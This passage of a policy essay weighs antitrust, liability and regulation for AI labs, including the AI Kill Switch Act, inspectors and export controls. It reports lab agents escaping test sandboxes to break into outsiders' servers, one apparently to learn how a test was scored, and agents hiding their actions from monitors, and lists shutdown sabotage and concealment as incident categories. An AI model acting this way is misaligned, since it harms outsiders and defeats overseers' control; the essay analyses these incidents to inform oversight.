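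In their complaint, the subscribers treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, making the deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not have to wait for one, and a day later its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The subscribers argue that asking for a waiver shows the labs knew the legal risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

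Agreeing in public that an industry should slow down is not the same as making a binding deal to do it, and the labs could point to the releases that followed to argue that no such deal existed. The subscribers don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down by itself or ask the government for rules. Huamani quotes their objection to a "shortcut" that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

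The lawsuit can discourage cooperation before any judge rules, because a careful lawyer may now advise a lab to share less about safety with its rivals. It is less clear how much the law forbids. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the government. The Justice Department, for example, can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan.

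One of these experts warned that safety might fail as an antitrust defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. Courts may therefore refuse to accept fewer break-ins as a justification for slower products, however much outsiders would benefit. Another expert thought the large developers had already proved that their incentives would not keep people safe, and preferred regulation set in advance to any agreement between the developers.

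### A coordination problem or a request for protection?

Critics suspect that the labs want an antitrust exemption to protect themselves from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a "ruse". The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Law360 article also describes the exemption that AI companies sought from Congress and regulators as broad, whereas Amodei's essay had asked for a narrow one. Senator Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law.

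The two-lab game can't settle this, because a price-fixing cartel has the same structure. Two airlines that agree to keep fares high both earn more, but each is tempted to undercut the other, so they need a way to enforce the agreement. Labs that agree to test more carefully are in the same position, but their agreement affects everyone else differently. Fixed fares only make passengers pay more, whereas more careful testing makes customers wait longer for new models but also means outsiders suffer fewer break-ins.

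Anthropic's commercial position gives critics a reason to be suspicious of its call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. A slower race would help the leading lab keep its lead. Amodei wrote that coordination would give labs time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage.

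Yet Altman and Musk also supported the proposal, and a lab that is behind has less to gain from preserving the current ranking. Their labs could still benefit if common limits kept newcomers out or cut the enormous cost of competing. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, refused to join an "AI OPEC" (Hoffman, 2026, *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*). His refusal fits a company that a cartel would hold back, but it also fits one that hopes to move fast while its rivals are careful.

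Trump unintentionally gave an argument that the labs are sincere when he asked why their leaders wanted rules that, if strongly enforced, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would have that effect, the labs can't be asking for them to protect their profits. But he may well be wrong about the effect, since large companies can usually pay for compliance more easily than small ones.

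Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators is better evidence of sincerity than anything its leaders said, because the company did not make it conditional on what its rivals did. Amodei reported in November that the evaluators had started work. But the commitment may also help Anthropic sell its models and shares, and it does not change the pace of the company's research.

Most likely, the labs face a real coordination problem and would also profit from some of the ways of solving it. The terms they propose therefore matter more than their motives. A rule requiring every lab to monitor its agents and test its sandboxes would protect outsiders directly and leave the labs free to compete on price, quality and speed. A technical standards body could probably write such a rule under existing antitrust law, as one of the Chamber's experts suggested. An agreement on how quickly models may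 improve would harm customers much more, and the leading labs could much more easily turn it to their own advantage.

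## What regulation adds, and what it costs

Weak commercial incentives don't by themselves justify regulation, because a government can misjudge risks too, and its rules can stop useful work. The case for a rule depends on whether it would do better than the deterrents labs already face. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; final version 1984) compares regulation with liability on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

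### Shavell's four questions

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, so it works best when the firm understands the risk better than officials do. This favours liability for agent experiments, since a lab knows far more about its models than any government does. But some of the precautions missing in 2026 required no special knowledge. Anyone who had tested Irregular's network could have discovered that it was connected to the internet. A government that received reports from every lab might also notice patterns that no single lab can see, such as three labs' agents attacking outsiders during the same contractor's tests.

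Liability could in principle deter another break-in the size of the one at Hugging Face, because OpenAI could easily have compensated the company. But no lab could pay for a disaster costing trillions of dollars, so the threat of damages would not make labs careful enough to prevent one. Regulation could still require them to take the necessary precautions.

The strongest argument for regulation is that a lab may escape a lawsuit, whereas an inspector can act without waiting for a victim. Outsiders took four months to connect OpenAI to the attack on RubyGems, and victims with purely financial losses may have no claim. Hugging Face chose not to sue even after OpenAI had admitted its role.

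Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because a court examines a firm's conduct only after an accident, while an inspector must also check firms that never cause one. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, adds that courts should therefore examine each case in more detail than regulators do. Suppose labs run 1,000 experiments, each with a 0.5% chance of an accident. Inspecting them all at $20,000 each would cost $20 million, while trying the five expected accidents in court at $2 million each would cost $10 million. But liability has this advantage only if accidents come to light and somebody sues. Software can also make checking much cheaper. For example, Anthropic needed about a day to find the break-ins among its 141,006 test runs.

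Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident between private parties, while serious hazards to health or the environment are better handled by direct rules. Agent experiments don't fit neatly into either group, because most are harmless but a few could do enormous harm.

### When an imperfect rule is better than nothing

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds that neither liability nor regulation is always better, and that using both is generally best. Regulators lack perfect information, and liability only partly deters firms because they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay damages.

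The accident model's worked example shows why. The best level of precaution for society was $3.0 million. Suppose a regulator mistakenly requires $2.0 million or $5.0 million instead. The table gives the expected cost to society of one experiment, including the precaution.

| Share of the harm the lab bears (*s*) | No rule | Minimum of 2.0 | Minimum of 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
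| 0.1 | 10.7 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| 0.05 | 20.0 | 4.7 | 5.1 |

The lower minimum doesn't affect a lab that bears half of the harm, because that lab already spends 2.3, but it greatly improves the behaviour of a lab that bears only a tenth. The higher minimum also improves the behaviour of careless labs, but makes the more careful lab pay for precautions that barely reduce the risk.

Enforcement also costs money. If it adds 1.0 to the cost of every experiment, the lower minimum saves a net 5.0 when the lab bears a tenth of the harm and wastes 1.0 when the lab bears half. The minimum is then worthwhile if more than one experiment in six is of the first kind. Nobody knows the real proportion, and the curve is invented, but a modest minimum can be a sensible precaution when *s* is so uncertain.

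### Rules for tests inside the lab

The easiest rules to defend would require precautions that security specialists already understand. Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that the testing failures at OpenAI and Anthropic came from faulty test environments, not from models outsmarting the people overseeing them, and that long-standing cybersecurity standards would have prevented the failures.

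This fits Anthropic's break-ins better than OpenAI's. A routine check would have revealed the open connection that Anthropic's agents used, but OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw. A standard could not have identified that flaw in advance, but it could have required a second barrier and somebody to watch for suspicious traffic.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a position between security specialists, who mostly blame negligence, and AI safety researchers, who mostly blame a failure to give models the right goals. They agree that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but they argue that 30-year-old security methods alone are not enough to control agents, and they expect the problem to get harder as agents improve. They would spend any extra money on control, which means limiting what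 a misbehaving agent can do, before trying to give models better goals.

Kapoor and Narayanan want more research on control, practical tools based on that research, and changes inside companies so that staff actually use the tools. The last is especially relevant to OpenAI, where a security tool raised an alarm about a test in June and staff let the test continue. Kapoor and Narayanan also want policymakers to clarify the law so that companies are liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how labs organize and supervise their work.

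They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. This bears directly on the argument from self-interest, and it is notable because they generally expect AI to spread and cause problems gradually, as earlier technologies did. They still think the incidents support that expectation, since the agents' bad behaviour became public while the agents were doing little damage and concealing their actions badly. That is reassuring only if somebody is looking for such behaviour, and some of Anthropic's break-ins were about three months old when the company found them.

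A minimum standard for internal tests could require someone outside the test team to confirm that the network is closed. It could also require a monitor that alerts a person with the authority to stop the test, and records that let investigators trace an attack. OpenAI already does much of this, using on average about 20% more computing power for the work it monitors. A legal minimum would extend similar protections to labs that have not yet had an embarrassing accident. It would also stop labs from gaining time on their rivals by skipping these protections, something neither lab in the two-lab game could do alone.

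Wider incident reporting would address hidden accidents. Thallam suggests that Congress could create a reporting regime, which would need to cover what existing state laws miss. The simplest rule would require a report whenever an agent enters an outsider's computer without permission, even if it does no damage. A lab could apply this rule without first deciding whether its model had been deceptive or how close the incident had come to a catastrophe. The rule would produce many trivial reports, so a short notice might be enough for minor cases. It would also have to require labs to search their records for these incidents, because otherwise a lab could comply without ever looking for them.

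### The AI Kill Switch Act

The best-known federal bill might not have applied to the July break-in. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users, stop a model from running or shut it down completely. Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. If the department determined that one had occurred, it could order the company to take proportionate action, including a shutdown.

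The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A model hides a capability, intention or action from the systems that monitor it or shut it down.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

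The damage threshold is a tenth of California's, and the last category has none. But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses.) Without that exclusion, the last category would seem to cover an agent that attacks a stranger's servers to learn how a test is scored. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an event identical to the July break-in would not appear to trigger the emergency power.

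In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), however, the sponsors present the bill as an answer to the problems the OpenAI incident caused, although the same sentence also refers to a "deployed" model.

The department might argue that the attack on Hugging Face's live servers took place outside the test. Under the bill, red-teaming happens in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a lab could dispute this. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out another gap in the bill, which covers systems offered to third parties. OpenAI had never released the research model that did most of the damage.

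The exclusion for testing has a sensible purpose. Labs deliberately provoke models into deceiving and disobeying them, and without the exclusion they might have to report each time they succeeded. Congress could keep the exclusion for behaviour that stays inside the test environment and remove it for anything that reaches an outsider's computers.

Even then, the emergency power could only limit the damage. It takes effect after an incident, and in July OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until more than a week after it began. The government cannot order a company to stop something that neither of them knows about. The duty to report could help with later accidents, but the bill keeps companies' nonpublic information confidential, so customers might learn nothing from the reports.

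The fines are also modest for the largest labs. A company would pay up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the rate Kahn reported in August, Anthropic was taking in about $178 million a day. If it defied an emergency order to withdraw its main product, the maximum fine would be about 11% of that revenue. The Attorney General could also go to court, which would probably worry the lab more than the fine.

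In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January. If Congress doesn't, the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will then be better placed to promote it, because House Democrats take control in January and have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

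### Inspectors and the power to stop a run

Amodei's November essay proposes more demanding legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, limits on how quickly AI can help build its successors, and a slower pace of progress overall. The proposal is only an outline. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

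The outline covers internal experiments much better than the Kill Switch Act does. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that labs would have to assess the risks of each advanced model when they start training it or using it internally. Government agencies or private testers they license would check the model for dangerous abilities. The government could block a training run as well as a release. Parekh thinks this comes close to requiring a licence to train.

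The power to block a training run is most useful against disasters that would cost more than the lab could pay, because the threat of damages deters those least. It is a poor tool for preventing smaller break-ins. Stopping an entire training run over one badly configured test network would cost far more than fixing the network.

Inspectors would help with the smaller cases. Amodei would model inspection on bank supervision, in which government examiners work on site. Inspectors would have access similar to an employee's and would check that safety practices work as the lab describes them. An inspector might have connected the agents' notes that OpenAI staff saw in May with the alert in June, but might also have missed the connection, as OpenAI's own staff did. A legal right of access would at least stop the lab from deciding which parts of its response outsiders may examine. Ramakrishnan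 similarly calls for neutral experts to check whether labs investigate their own risks.

Some evidence suggests that official criticism can change a large company. Lawfare reports that Microsoft's chief executive sent all staff a memo about the importance of security shortly after the US Cyber Safety Review Board blamed the company for a "cascade of security failures". Microsoft also had customers to reassure, so the board's criticism may not have been the only reason for the memo. Lawfare contrasts the US board with a new Australian one that is not allowed to apportion blame, which limits its ability to say that an organization made poor decisions.

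The most unusual part of Amodei's outline is a waiting period before a new model can help build the next one. He recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days but has committed Anthropic to only 14, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Reuters attributes the difference to the pressure to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. A lab that wanted more caution but feared falling behind might behave this way, and a rule that applied to every lab would remove some of that fear.

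The same report also has evidence for the other side. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, although Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Staff used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, so investors were watching closely when it accepted the delay. A company may well be more willing to delay when it can choose for how long.

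Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay the same day calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes. Parekh notes that they proposed neither a waiting period nor a government role in enforcement.

### Licensed private regulators

Governments may struggle to hire people who can inspect advanced AI. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that private companies should do much of the work. Their system has four steps:

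1. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve those results.
3. Each AI company must buy regulation from one of them, but can choose which.
4. The government checks the regulators' performance and can take away their licences.

The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of supervising labs. They could also pay more than a government agency and change their methods without waiting for a new law, so the proposal is a good answer to officials' limited expertise and outdated rules.

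The main weakness of Hadfield and Clark's proposal is that a lab may choose the most lenient regulator. They rely on the government to prevent this by checking results, but serious accidents are too rare for it to tell quickly which regulators are good. If a lax regulator allowed a 1% chance of a disaster each year, it would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years. The government would also need to count near misses, so it would depend on honest incident reports.

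The small number of labs makes this worse. A regulator with five clients of equal size would lose a fifth of its income if it offended one. Irregular's reluctance to say whether other clients had been affected shows how a company in that position may behave. The government could assign regulators to labs, but that would reduce the competition that is supposed to improve the regulators' methods.

### Whether large firms would write the rules

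The labs asking for regulation are also the companies best able to afford it. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry controls the rules meant to control it. If complying with a new law cost every company $20 million a year, a lab with $65 billion in annual revenue would spend about 0.03% of it on compliance, while a lab with $500 million would spend 4%.

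Large firms can also gain when a new law removes existing rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules gives much more detail on overriding state law (preemption) than on how to measure risk or who would assess the labs. If Congress adopted such a plan too quickly, labs could escape state rules before the federal ones were ready.

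The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has already raised this issue. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in areas including audits and incident reports. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws offering more protection and override only weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast reports that the revised text had not appeared by late November. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would also let states go further.

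Some critics of the labs still see value in regulation. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition is dangerous, and thinks regulation can change which uses of a technology are profitable. But Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself. Distrust of the labs' motives is therefore also a reason to have independent officials write the rules.

The details of a law can reduce the danger. Congress could exempt small companies, as the Kill Switch Act does with its revenue threshold. It could also base duties on what an agent can do, so that a small firm running harmless tests would have few duties, and refuse to give companies immunity from lawsuits in exchange for compliance. Parekh reports that Amodei wants federal law to mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and doesn't want compliance to protect AI companies from liability. A lab seeking only to protect itself would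 be unlikely to ask for either.

### Whether rules can keep up

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likens the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. He says that four years ago AI could barely write a sensible line of code, and that it now does most of the programming at the big labs. If the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles every four months, as Trout and colleagues report, it grows eightfold in the year after a rule takes effect.

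A detailed rule about a particular kind of sandbox could become useless in that time, or force labs to keep paying for a precaution that no longer works. A rule that agents must not reach outsiders' computers would last longer, because it leaves the method to the lab. But it gives the lab less guidance, and an inspector can't easily tell whether the lab is complying until something goes wrong. It is probably most practical to put the goal in the law and let an agency update the technical standards. The Kill Switch Act would require annual updates to some of its rules. Even annual updates might be slow, but a check that somebody reads the alerts will not become outdated soon.

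### Whether labs would run fewer useful tests

If every dangerous-capability test needed a permit, labs might run fewer of them and release models they understand less well. Outsiders would also lose the warning these tests can give. This is a serious objection to any power to stop internal work, and a reason to let labs run routine tests once they meet a general standard.

Courts can discourage useful work too. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue that when courts make mistakes, the risk of an unpredictable lawsuit discourages innovation that would benefit society. A government can reduce that risk by gathering information in advance and setting a clear safety standard. In their model, a firm that meets the standard should sometimes face lower damages and sometimes none at all.

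In the worked example, strict liability led the lab to cancel a careful test that would have cost 4.0 in total but was worth 3.5 to the lab and 1.0 to outsiders. If labs that met the required standard owed no damages, this lab would pay only about 3.1 and would run the test, as long as the paperwork cost less than 0.4.

This conflicts with Amodei's view that compliance should not protect labs from lawsuits. Full protection would be risky while officials are still learning what the standard should be, because a lab could meet a weak standard and ignore a danger it knew about. If compliance reduced the damages a lab owed but did not eliminate them, the lab would still have some incentive to do more than the standard requires, and it would have more certainty than labs have now.

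### The 2026 export controls

The US government has already tried to restrict advanced models without a law written for the purpose. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models with advanced hacking abilities. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic cut off all its customers because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

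The episode raised doubts about officials' expertise. According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #173*, the administration said Fable could return once Anthropic fixed a "jailbreak", a way of getting around the model's refusals. In thezvi's view, this was impossible because a model that can write secure code must also understand how insecure code fails, so Anthropic could have blocked more requests only by making Fable worse at programming. If this is right, officials set the condition without understanding the product.

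Officials need less expertise to enforce simple precautions than to decide which abilities are too dangerous. An inspector can check whether a test network is connected to the internet without understanding how Fable writes code. Specialist evaluators, including licensed private ones, could help with judgments about dangerous abilities. But government expertise doesn't guarantee safety, as the UK AI Security Institute's own incidents showed.

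The controls also did nothing about agent experiments. Officials used a drastic power on publicly visible products, but no one noticed the break-ins during Anthropic's own tests until late July.

LawAI objects to the government using powers not designed for advanced AI, with no due process for the company, and calls for legislation to fix this as soon as possible. Lieu's office likewise says the department had to "awkwardly use an export law". Later events suggest the problem was wider than one order. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that officials had in practice created a licensing system, although the president's June order on early access to models disclaimed one. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

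Opponents of regulation can fairly cite this as an example of what officials do with broad powers. But it happened without an AI licensing law, so refusing to pass one would not prevent it from happening again. A law could set out when the government may act and how a company can challenge the decision, which is why Amodei asks for a defined process.

The Kill Switch Act shows how much protection such a process might give. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and the department would have five days to answer. If the department did not reply, the order would stand. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. But asking the department to reconsider would not suspend the order, and the bill offers no compensation for a needless shutdown.

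The company and its customers would bear the losses from an unnecessary shutdown. Officials would face blame if they failed to stop a disaster, so they might shut down too much. The bill would require them to explain each order to Congress, which would give them some reason to be careful. Publishing a version of each explanation would help companies and customers judge whether the order was justified.
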